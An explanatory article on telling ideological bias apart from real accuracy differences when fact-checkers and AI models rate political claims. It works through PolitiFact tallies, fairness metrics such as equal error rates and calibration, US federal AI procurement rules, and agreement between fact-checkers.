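# Telling ideological bias apart from real differences in accuracy between political groups

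## The problem: one party's claims are rated false more often

Journalists, and now AI models, check public claims against evidence and publish a verdict on each. When one political party's claims are rated false more often than another's, that party may make more false claims. The judge, meaning the person or model that gives the verdict, may also be ideologically biased, judging claims with equally strong evidence differently because of the political side they come from or favour. The verdict gap is the difference between the two parties in the share of their claims rated false. The gap alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and there are others.

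### A dispute over the same numbers

Much of the American argument concerns PolitiFact, a fact-checking site founded in 2007. Its staff rate statements on a six-point scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False (formerly Barely True), False, and Pants on Fire, which is for claims they consider both false and ridiculous.

In August 2009, during the fight over Barack Obama's health care reform, the political scientist John Sides tallied PolitiFact's health care ratings in *Scoring Truthfulness in the Health Care Debate*, a post on the politics site Good Authority. PolitiFact had given one of its two worst ratings to 16 of 21 claims (76%) by Republicans and other opponents of the reform, and to 5 of 18 claims (28%) by Democrats and other supporters. Sides warned that PolitiFact had not sampled the claims systematically and might have chosen the most inflammatory ones. He still thought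 the numbers fitted casual observation: "opponents of health care reform have been more dishonest than supporters." When a commenter objected that this was too strong, Sides added that the results were provisional.

Eric Ostermeier, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, published a much larger count on the blog Smart Politics in February 2011, covering 511 statements that PolitiFact had rated over 13 months. PolitiFact had checked current and former officeholders of the two parties about equally often, with 191 Republican statements and 179 Democratic ones. It gave one of its two worst ratings to 74 of the Republican statements (39%) and 22 of the Democratic ones (12%). Sides had found roughly the same three-to-one ratio, but Ostermeier drew the opposite conclusion from it. PolitiFact had explained how it rated statements but not how it chose them. Its editor, Bill Adair,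 had told a television interviewer that the staff check what they are curious about and what they think is wrong. Ostermeier thought this looked like hunting, "and the game is elephants", the Republican emblem. He acknowledged that Republicans might make more false claims, but said PolitiFact had offered no evidence that this guided its choices.

Neither conclusion follows from the counts. Sides had only 39 claims, which he sorted partly by party and partly by stance on a single reform. Ostermeier's sample is large enough to rule out chance, but he assumed for the sake of analysis that the ratings were fair. He also had no record of the statements PolitiFact passed over, so nobody can tell whether the staff ignored Democratic falsehoods or found few to check.

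Partisan selection of claims could either widen or narrow the gap. If the staff checked Republicans on slight suspicion and Democrats only on strong suspicion, more of the Republican claims would turn out to be true, and the gap would shrink. To produce Ostermeier's gap by selection alone, the staff would have to do something closer to the reverse, picking out flagrant Republican falsehoods while checking ordinary Democratic claims.

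Ostermeier's data include commentators and advocacy groups that had never held office. Among these, conservatives got one of the two worst ratings on 29% of statements and liberals on 31%. If the newsroom were hostile to the right in general, or if conservatives generally disregarded facts, conservatives would probably have done worse than liberals. But the sample is only about 85 statements, and conservatives do somewhat worse (50% against 41%) if Barely True also counts as a bad rating.

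In The Nation's *Reality Bites Republicans*, the journalist Chris Mooney examined 315 ratings from another newsroom, the *Washington Post*, whose Fact-Checker column gives misleading claims up to four "Pinocchios." Republicans averaged 2.45 Pinocchios and Democrats 2.12. Republicans got the worst rating 33 times and Democrats 12 times, while Democrats got the mildest rating 40 times and Republicans 26 times. Mooney thought the simplest explanation was that Republicans were more egregiously wrong. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the column at the time, suspected that the gap came from the Republican primary season, when candidates were attacking one another. Similar gaps at two newsrooms make a quirk of one newsroom a less likely cause, but they do little to rule out political leanings that both share.

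Some participants later changed their position. The journalism scholar Lucas Graves wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that by 2013 Sides doubted that much could be learned from such data about the parties' truthfulness. Graves thought cautious inferences were still possible. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that stand out, so their ratings are a poor measure of political speech as a whole but a fair way to detect flagrant falsehood.

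In 2012, Adair told a caller on the television network C-SPAN that he did not keep score. Mediaite's *PolitiFact Founder Willing to Reveal Which Party Lies More* reports that, years later on the same programme, he said this answer was a lie meant to show impartiality, that PolitiFact kept score by individual, and that the pattern between the parties was "unmistakable". According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rising 'epidemic of political lying'* (2024), his book on political lying says that 55% of the Republican statements PolitiFact checked from 2016 to 2021 were false, compared with 31% of the Democratic statements.

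NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, tallies PolitiFact's ratings and treats the results as proof of bias. *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025) covers ratings of politicians and officials from January to May 2025. It found that PolitiFact rated Republicans Mostly False or worse in 58 of 68 checks, and Democrats in 9 of 22. NewsBusters gives the Democratic total as 23, but its own breakdown adds up to 22. The article also includes figures for 2024, and *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) and *Zero Lies!* (2026) continue the count.

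| Period | Republican checks on the false side | Democratic checks on the false side | Verdict gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Sep 2024 | 88 of 107 (82%) | 31 of 75 (41%) | 41 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 27 |
| Jan–May 2025 | 58 of 68 (85%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 44 |
| Jun–Oct 2025 | 52 of 62 (84%) | 4 of 21 (19%) | 65 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 11 (0%) | 69 |

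Republican claims are rated false more often in every period, but the size of the gap is unstable, mostly because the Democratic samples are tiny. If one in five of the Democratic claims PolitiFact checks were false, a set of eleven checks would still contain no false claims about one time in twelve. By the end of June 2026, the share of Democratic claims rated false that year had risen from zero to 31%, against 71% for Republicans, as NewsBusters' executive editor Tim Graham reported in *Alert The Media! PolitiFact Located a Lying Dem* (2026). Graham was still making the charge in November, in *TILT CHECK* (2026).

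NewsBusters also emphasizes the raw totals, 58 false-side ratings against 9. Those totals depend on both how often PolitiFact checks a party and how often the checked claims fail. In a passage that The Daily Signal quotes and disputes, PolitiFact says that it does not keep count, and that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. The numbers of checks are at least consistent with more frequent checking of the party in power, since Republicans held the White House in 2025 and drew three times as many checks as Democrats, whereas the split was nearly even in 2010, under Obama. The share of checked claims that failed was higher for Republicans in both years, even though the party in power had changed.

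A single speaker can also strongly affect a party's figure. Donald Trump accounted for 24 of the 68 Republican checks in early 2025, and PolitiFact rated all 24 on the false side. Without him, the Republican share is 34 of 44, or 77%, still far above the Democratic share. NewsBusters words its headlines less carefully, but it says the count is not meant to imply that PolitiFact got the individual checks wrong, and its complaint is mainly about targeting.

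### Four possible causes

When one party's claims are rated false more often, an evaluator has to consider four possible causes. Disputes over the ratings are mostly about two of them, a real difference in accuracy and a skewed choice of which claims to rate.

- The groups differ in accuracy. A group's base rate is the share of its claims that are false, in a stated population of claims. The population matters: a party's base rate for health care claims in 2009 need not match its base rate for all claims in 2025.
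- The claims were selected differently. Claim selection is the process that decides which claims enter a fact-check collection or test set. It is rarely random. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles carry a True or Mostly True verdict, according to earlier research that Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, and nobody would take that for the share of true statements in ordinary political speech.
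- The reference labels are slanted. These are the true/false ratings that an evaluation treats as correct. If they lean to one side, a judge who shares the lean looks accurate and an even-handed judge looks biased.
- The judge is biased, and would give a different verdict on equally strong evidence if the claim came from, or favoured, the other side.

The PolitiFact tallies count verdicts but include no reference labels, or independent answers to compare the verdicts with, so readers cannot tell from them how often PolitiFact was wrong about either party. When a developer tests an AI model against PolitiFact's ratings, those ratings become the reference labels, and any bias in the staff's judgments becomes bias in the labels.

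Several of these causes can operate at once. Republicans could have made more false claims in 2025, and PolitiFact's staff could also have been quicker to notice them, so evidence for one cause is not evidence against another. Causes can also offset each other, so a small gap or no gap doesn't prove that the fact-checker is fair.

### A running example

Suppose Party A and Party B each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 of A's and 400 of B's are false. The base rates of false claims are then 20% and 40%. A judge rates every claim. For both parties, the judge correctly rates 80% of false claims as false and wrongly rates 10% of true claims as false.

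| Party A | Judge calls it false | Judge calls it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Claim is true | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

| Party B | Judge calls it false | Judge calls it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Claim is true | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, the share of false claims that the judge calls false, is 80% for both A (160 of 200) and B (320 of 400). The false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that the judge calls false, is 10% for both (80 of 800 and 60 of 600). Precision, the share of claims called false that are false, is 67% for A (160 of 240) but 84% for B (320 of 380). The judge applies the same standard to both, but a "false" verdict is wrong about twice as often for A's claims as for B's because A makes more true claims and fewer false ones.

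The judge calls 24% of A's claims false and 38% of B's, a verdict gap of 14 points. The general relation is:

share called false = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If both parties face the same detection and false-alarm rates, the verdict gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here the gap is 20 points × (0.80 − 0.10) = 14 points. In this setting, an even-handed judge who makes mistakes will understate the real difference between the parties.

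Suppose the judge distrusts claims because they come from B, and calls 120 of B's 600 true claims false instead of 60. The judge then calls 440 of B's claims false in total, and the verdict gap becomes 20 points. That equals the real difference in base rates, so anyone who checked only the gap would think this judge perfect, although true claims from B are now twice as likely to be called false as true claims from A. A judge who favours B can be just as hard to spot. If the judge catches only 200 of B's 400 false claims and calls 40 of its true ones false, the total is 240, the same as for A, and the verdict gap is zero.

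The way claims are selected or labelled can mislead even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose 20% of A's claims and 40% of B's are false. If a fact-checker samples A's claims at random but picks B's because they sound wrong, and 60% of those picked from B are false, the measured gap will be about 40 points instead of 20, even though every verdict is correct. Wrong reference labels can also make an accurate judge look lenient towards B. If B made 400 false claims and the labels wrongly mark 60 of its true claims as false too, a judge who gets every claim right will seem to miss 60 of B's 460 "false" claims and none of A's.

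### Why it matters for AI models, and where to start

X users made more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to the AI models Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Renault and colleagues found in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) that both models rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. In the United States, how such a gap is interpreted now has contractual consequences. White House budget director Russell Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told federal agencies to require both "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" of the language models they buy. A developer would compromise truth-seeking by closing a gap that reflects real differences in accuracy, or fail on neutrality by leaving a biased gap in place.

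The order of the checks matters, because a mistake in an early one spoils those that come after it.

1. Decide what "unbiased" will mean. The judge in the tables has equal detection and false-alarm rates for the two parties but unequal precision, so the verdict on that judge depends on the standard.
2. Check the reference labels for political slant, since every measured error rate depends on them.
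3. Find out how the claims entered the test set, and correct for claim selection where possible.
4. Estimate the base rates, for a stated population of claims, to learn whether the groups really differ in accuracy.
5. Compare the judge's errors across groups, along with its threshold, the probability of falsehood above which it calls a claim false.
6. Run a swap test: change only the named speaker, party or source of a claim and see whether the verdict changes. Unequal error rates can arise because one party's claims are harder to judge, and the swap test holds the claim itself fixed.

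## Choosing what "unbiased" will mean

The first judge in the running example has equal error rates for the two parties but unequal precision, 67% for Party A and 84% for Party B. An evaluator who has not chosen a standard in advance can pick whichever measure supports the conclusion they prefer.

The same argument broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Much of the theory of fair prediction grew out of this dispute, and most of it applies to fact-checking,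 with "is false" in place of "will reoffend".

### Five candidate standards

- Equal shares rated false: the judge calls the same percentage of each party's claims false, so the verdict gap is zero.
- Equal error rates: the detection rate is the same for both parties, and so is the false-alarm rate.
- Calibration by group: of the claims to which the judge gives a 70% chance of being false, 70% turn out false for A and 70% for B, and likewise at every other level. For a judge who says only "true" or "false", the nearest equivalent is equal precision.
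- One threshold for all: the judge calls a claim false above the same probability of falsehood, whichever party made it.
- The same verdict whoever speaks: changing the named speaker or party leaves the verdict as it was.

Equal shares are the easiest standard to check, because the evaluator needs no reference labels and so cannot be misled by slanted ones. The standard makes sense when there is good reason to believe the base rates are equal. Otherwise it penalizes accuracy. In the running example, a judge who makes no mistakes calls 20% of A's claims and 40% of B's false, and so fails the standard. To pass at 30% each, the judge would have to flag at least 100 of A's true claims and let through at least 100 of B's false ones. A party could also make more false claims without its share of "false" verdicts going up.

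The other four standards are harder to dismiss, and they conflict with one another.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that with base rates this far apart, a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates. The proof is a single identity, in which p is the base rate:

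false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

The identity follows from counting. The detection rate fixes how many false claims the judge catches. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of true claims gives the false-alarm rate. If precision and detection are both 80% for both parties, the running example comes out like this:

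| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 400 |
| False claims caught | 160 | 320 |
| All claims called false | 200 | 400 |
| True claims wrongly called false | 40 | 80 |
| All true claims | 800 | 600 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 13.3% |

A true claim is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged if it comes from B as if it comes from A. As long as precision and detection are the same for both parties, that ratio depends only on the base rates. Raising both to 98% cuts the false-alarm rates to 0.5% for A and 1.3% for B, which makes the gap much smaller in percentage points but leaves the ratio at 2.7. For COMPAS, the base rates alone would give a ratio of about 1.6. The observed ratio was higher mainly because the tool also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

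This judge calls exactly 20% of A's claims and 40% of B's false, so the verdict gap matches the real 20-point difference. The judge with equal error rates, described at the start, has a gap of only 14 points. The judge with unequal false-alarm rates is therefore better for anyone who wants an accurate count of the parties' falsehoods.

Equal precision is weak evidence of fairness, however, because bias can produce it. If the judge who wrongly flags 10% of each party's true claims grew suspicious of B and flagged 160 of its 600 true claims instead of 60, precision for B would fall from 84% to 67%, the same as for A. The judge would then count as fair by this standard, despite flagging B's true claims at 2.7 times the rate of A's.

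### The impossibility theorem

Judges who give probabilities face a similar conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. In terms of claims, they are:

1. The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
2. True claims get the same average probability of falsehood in both groups.
3. False claims get the same average probability of falsehood in both groups.

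The last two conditions correspond to equal error rates. The theorem shows that all three conditions can hold together only if the judge predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The idea of the proof fits in two lines. Let x be the average probability that the judge gives to true claims and y the average for false claims. By the last two conditions, x and y are the same for both parties. By calibration, the probabilities given to a party's claims must add up to the number of its claims that are false. So for A and B:

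800x + 200y = 200

600x + 400y = 400

Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 400 gives 4x + y = 1 and 1.5x + y = 1, and the only solution is x = 0, y = 1. The judge must give every true claim a probability of zero and every false claim a probability of one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions, including one in which a useless judge gives every claim the base rate.

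The theorem holds for human judges as well as algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a judge can nearly meet all three conditions only if the judge is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. A model that checks quoted statistics against an official table might be nearly perfect, but one that rates contested claims about the economy will not be.

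Requiring a judge to call equal shares of both groups' claims false also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates. A calibrated judge gives A's claims an average probability of being false of 20%, and B's an average of 40%. A judge with equal error rates can call equal shares false only if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the claims are true.

*Spanning in and Spacing out?* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) looks for a way around the theorem by defending a weaker condition than calibration. This condition, Spanning, requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest probabilities the judge gives its claims. Spanning is compatible with equal error rates, but it is too weak to be much use in an audit. A judge whose probabilities for B's claims run from 5% to 95% would pass at almost any base rate, however slanted the probabilities were.

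### What an unequal false-alarm rate means

False-alarm rates of 5% and 13.3% can be read as an injustice or as arithmetic.

On the first reading, B's honest speakers bear an undeserved burden. Chouldechova calculated this burden for a simple policy in which a high-risk score adds a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by that fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates. If a "false" label reduces a post's readership by 1,000, true posts from A lose 50 readers on average and true posts from B lose 133.

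On the second reading, nobody has treated B unfairly, because any judge with 80% precision and 80% detection for both parties would produce the same two figures, even one who never saw a party name.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend the second reading and argue that error rates are a bad test of discrimination. They prefer one threshold for all, set by how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly flagging a true claim is four times as bad as missing a false one, the judge should call a claim false only when the probability of falsehood is above 80%. The threshold should differ by party only if the relative harm of the two mistakes does. Unequal treatment shows up in claims close to the threshold, but an error rate averages over all of a party's claims, including many far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

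A variant of the running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the evidence divides claims into shaky ones, 60% of which are false, and solid ones, 10% of which are false, whichever party makes them. A makes 200 shaky claims and 800 solid ones, and B makes 600 shaky and 400 solid, so the base rates of false claims are still 20% and 40%. A judge who knows these probabilities and flags claims that are more than 50% likely to be false flags every shaky claim and no solid one.

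| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims called false | 200 | 600 |
| True claims among them | 80 | 240 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated, applies one threshold and ignores party, but wrongly flags B's true claims at four times the rate of A's. To bring B's false-alarm rate down to 10% without changing A's, the judge could flag only 150 of B's 600 shaky claims. The other 450 would pass on evidence no better than the evidence that got A's claims flagged, so equalizing the false-alarm rates to pass a test for ideological bias would make the judge biased in favor of B.

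Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the Broward County data, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They assumed that the best policy was to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false-alarm rates was to lower that threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. Making the predictions worse could also equalize the rates. When the researchers gradually blurred the risk scores of black defendants, the false-alarm rates matched only once those scores were barely better than chance.

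False-alarm rates can change even if the judge does not. If A adds 800 undisputed truths to its speeches, and the judge in the table passes every one, A's false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 5%.

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a forecaster who states each coin's true chance of landing heads. No forecast could be fairer, but if two rooms contain different mixes of coins, the error rates will differ between the rooms. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the forecaster needs data only about the coin in question, while most machine-learning systems judge a person from data about other people. The objection also matters for fact-checking. A model that weighs the evidence for a claim is like Hedden's forecaster, but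 his thought experiment doesn't justify marking a claim down because the speaker's party has often been wrong.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves but give reason to suspect unfairness. Hellman proposes comparing groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives, which here means the ratio of true claims wrongly flagged to false claims missed. Hellman also argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how to act towards them. A platform that hides posts is acting, so it cannot justify the harm to honest speakers just by pointing out that its labels are equally reliable for both parties.

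As a way to detect bias, though, Hellman's ratio has the same weakness as the error rates. The judge with 80% precision and 80% detection makes as many wrong flags as misses for each party, 40 of each for A and 80 of each for B, so the ratio raises no suspicion. The judge who sorts claims into shaky and solid makes 80 of each for A, but 240 wrong flags and 40 misses for B. Those unequal ratios would look suspicious, although this judge treats equal evidence equally. An unequal ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor reason to conclude that a judge is biased.

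The weakness of a single threshold is that it assumes the judge's probabilities are right. A judge who distrusts B might rate its solid claims as 55% likely to be false, and would then treat B unequally even while applying the same 50% threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the probabilities must be as accurate as possible, and that slanted outcome data can distort them. Finding out which threshold a judge uses takes further methods, such as outcome tests and signal detection.

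### Calibration, and whether the speaker should count

Calibration by group is the natural check on the probabilities. If a 70% rating means 70% for one party and 50% for the other, the ratings will mislead readers about one of them. But a judge can be calibrated and still discriminate by ignoring evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. If a bank scores applicants only by postal area, the scores may be calibrated for both black and white applicants, but the bank will refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. A fact-checker could do the same by studying each of A's claims closely while giving every one of B's a 40% chance of being false. The ratings for B would be calibrated, since 40% of its claims are false. But a fact-checker who flagged claims above a 50% threshold would miss all of B's false claims, and one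 who used a 30% threshold would flag all of B's claims, including the true ones.

Giving a claim the same verdict whoever makes it is the standard closest to the ordinary idea of impartiality, and an evaluator can test it without knowing which claims are true. But the speaker's identity can be evidence of whether a claim is true. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from criminal justice, where women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended less than half the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates the risk for women, which is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

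With political claims, the conflict appears when the evidence is thin. Suppose the judge can find no evidence for or against a claim. Calibration by group then requires a 20% probability of falsehood if A made the claim and 40% if B did. A judge who ignores the speaker has to give both the same probability, perhaps 30%, which is too high for A and too low for B. The speaker's party provides less additional information as the evidence gets stronger, and it provides none in the example of shaky and solid claims.

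A forecaster betting on unchecked claims would be right to use the party's record, but a published verdict should not rely on it, because readers take the verdict as a finding about the claim, and an honest member of B should not be judged by the party's average. When there is little evidence, "unproven" is the better verdict for both parties. The standard also does not cover bias in how a model treats the content of a claim. A model that never sees a speaker's name can still be stricter on arguments for tax cuts than on arguments for tax rises. Detecting this requires mirrored claims, which favour opposite sides and have equally strong evidence.

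### What US federal rules ask for

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

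The order contains none of the five standards. Its rule on developers depends on their intentions, which no comparison of rates can establish. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers.

Vought's December 2025 memo turned the order into purchasing rules, again without a numerical standard. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documentation on the model, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias evaluations. The memo's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is close to a test with mirrored claims. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there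 too. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since applied it unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory department-wide purchasing policy in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, wrote several drafts of a contract clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft no longer named DEI as the example of a dogma, and it let the government test models without disclosing the benchmarks in advance.

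The version that took effect on October 19, 2026 is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. The government keeps the right to test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

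In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Contractors must still, on request, supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles.

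The executive order and the budget memo remain in force. In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with both is mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Which standard for which purpose

A research audit that asks whether a judge is ideologically biased should define "unbiased" as applying one threshold to both parties and giving a statement the same verdict whoever says it, because both criteria require treating equal evidence equally. The audit should report error rates by party in its results, next to the base rates. Readers can then use Chouldechova's identity to calculate how large a gap in false positive rates to expect from an unbiased judge with the same precision and detection rate for both parties. A much larger gap needs an explanation other than the base rates.

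Labeling or hiding a post harms the speaker, so false-alarm rates matter even when bias is not the cause. To reduce that harm, a platform can raise the threshold for everyone, attach lighter penalties to uncertain verdicts, or improve the judge's accuracy. Better accuracy narrows the percentage-point gap in false-alarm rates between the parties while applying the same standard of evidence to everyone. Separate thresholds for the parties would be the wrong remedy. A platform that shows users a probability instead of a label should also check calibration for each group.

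The one standard that federal buyers should rule out is requiring a model to rate equal shares of each party's claims as false. If the parties' actual rates of false claims differ, a vendor could meet that standard only by giving up truthful answers. Accuracy against trustworthy reference labels, reported separately for each party, most closely matches the goal of truth-seeking. Swap tests and mirrored claims most closely match the goal of neutrality, although they measure a model's behavior, not its developer's intent. The federal rules set no pass mark, so the buyer and vendor should agree on one before testing, including the largest difference between the parties they will accept.

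## Checking the reference labels for political bias

Slanted reference labels can make a fair model look biased, and they can hide the bias of a model that shares their slant. Suppose again that the labellers in the running example wrongly mark 60 of B's 600 true claims as false. A model that makes no mistakes then appears to miss 13% of B's false claims (60 of 460) and none of A's. A second model that wrongly calls the same 60 claims false matches every label and gets a perfect score.

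| Verdicts on Party B's claims | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, scored against the truth | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect model, scored against the slanted labels | 87% | 0% |
| Slanted model, scored against the truth | 100% | 10% |
| Slanted model, scored against the slanted labels | 100% | 0% |

Only 3% of the 2,000 labels are wrong, but those errors are all biased in the same political direction. A bigger test set would not fix this, because the same labellers would keep making the same kind of error.

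The slant also distorts the scores of models that make ordinary mistakes. The even-handed judge, who catches 80% of each party's false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, would flag about 6 of the 60 true claims mislabelled as false. The judge would therefore appear to catch 326 of B's 460 "false" claims, or 71%, compared with 80% for A. A developer who trained the model to be harder on B until the two figures matched would introduce a bias against B.

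### Whether fact-checkers agree with one another

The easiest check is to see whether a second fact-checker gave the same verdict. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), the political scientist Chloe Lim compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Only about one statement in ten had verdicts from both. The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements around "Half True" and "Mostly False". The sample was 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 from the *Post*, with 77 statements in common, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023). The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance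 and 1 is perfect agreement.

The main study by the same team, Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), is much broader. The researchers used software to match claims across 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site that checks rumours of all kinds, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all from 2016 to 2022. They found a PolitiFact match for 749 Snopes claims, and the two sites had given 521 of these (70%) the same rating. They read the other 228 pairs and attributed 98 of the disagreements to differences between the rating scales, 59 to differences of focus, 57 to claims that were not really the same, and 13 to timing. That left one direct conflict, over a newspaper column by Ben Carson about deporting people for voter fraud.

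One conflict in 749 is a generous count. Dropping the 57 mismatched pairs is reasonable, and raises the share of identical ratings to about 75%, but the 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. When a claim said that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes rated it "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the members' office budgets had gone up. If choices like that regularly favored one party, they would amount to political bias.

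*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) looked at 513 statements from Donald Trump's first presidency that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. The *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims contained 397 of these statements (77%). Where both outlets had rated how bad a statement was, the ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.45. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on PolitiFact's Pants on Fire statements, but the *Post*'s ratings of the half-truths looked close to random.

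The researchers concluded that fact-checkers nearly always agree on whether a statement is false. Part of that agreement arises because the *Post*'s database held only claims it considered false or misleading, so a statement the *Post* had examined and accepted would look the same as one it had never examined. Two other results are better evidence. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8, with no disagreement about whether a statement was true.

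Fact-checkers seem to agree most when the question is coarse, such as whether a claim is accurate or inaccurate. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 races, on which three fact-checkers agreed at least 95% of the time. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that Michelle Amazeen's research on advertisements from those campaigns treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same.

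These comparisons all depend on claims that two outlets both happened to choose. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by hiring three professional fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. All three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and on 9% they gave three different verdicts. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. The researchers warn against training or testing a model on a single fact-checker's ratings, and this much disagreement supports their warning.

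None of this can rule out a shared slant. Two fact-checkers with the same prejudice against B would mislabel the same 60 claims and agree on everything. Even an unprejudiced fact-checker would agree with the slanted labels in the running example on 97% of claims, with a kappa of 0.93, far above the 0.52 in Lim's draft. A slant large enough to create a 13-point gap would therefore go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements.

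Fact-checkers can share a slant because they have similar politics, consult the same experts or read one another's work. In April 2021, Snopes rated "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, citing the Snopes article. Agreement is better evidence against a shared slant when the fact-checkers' politics differ, as they do in France. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) finds that the work of six French fact-checkers attached to media outlets followed the outlet's political slant. They checked their own side less often, and when they did, they were more likely to choose statements they judged correct. A similar analysis for the United States gave similar results. This pattern doesn't separate the choice of claims from the verdicts, so it does not show that any individual verdict was wrong.

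An evaluator with two sets of labels can learn more from the direction of the disagreements than from their number. Suppose two fact-checkers disagree on 40 claims from Party A and 40 from Party B. If the first is harsher than the second on 20 of Party A's claims and 35 of Party B's, at least one of them is probably treating the parties differently, but the evaluator can't tell which one from these counts alone.

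### Half-truths, compound claims and withdrawn verdicts

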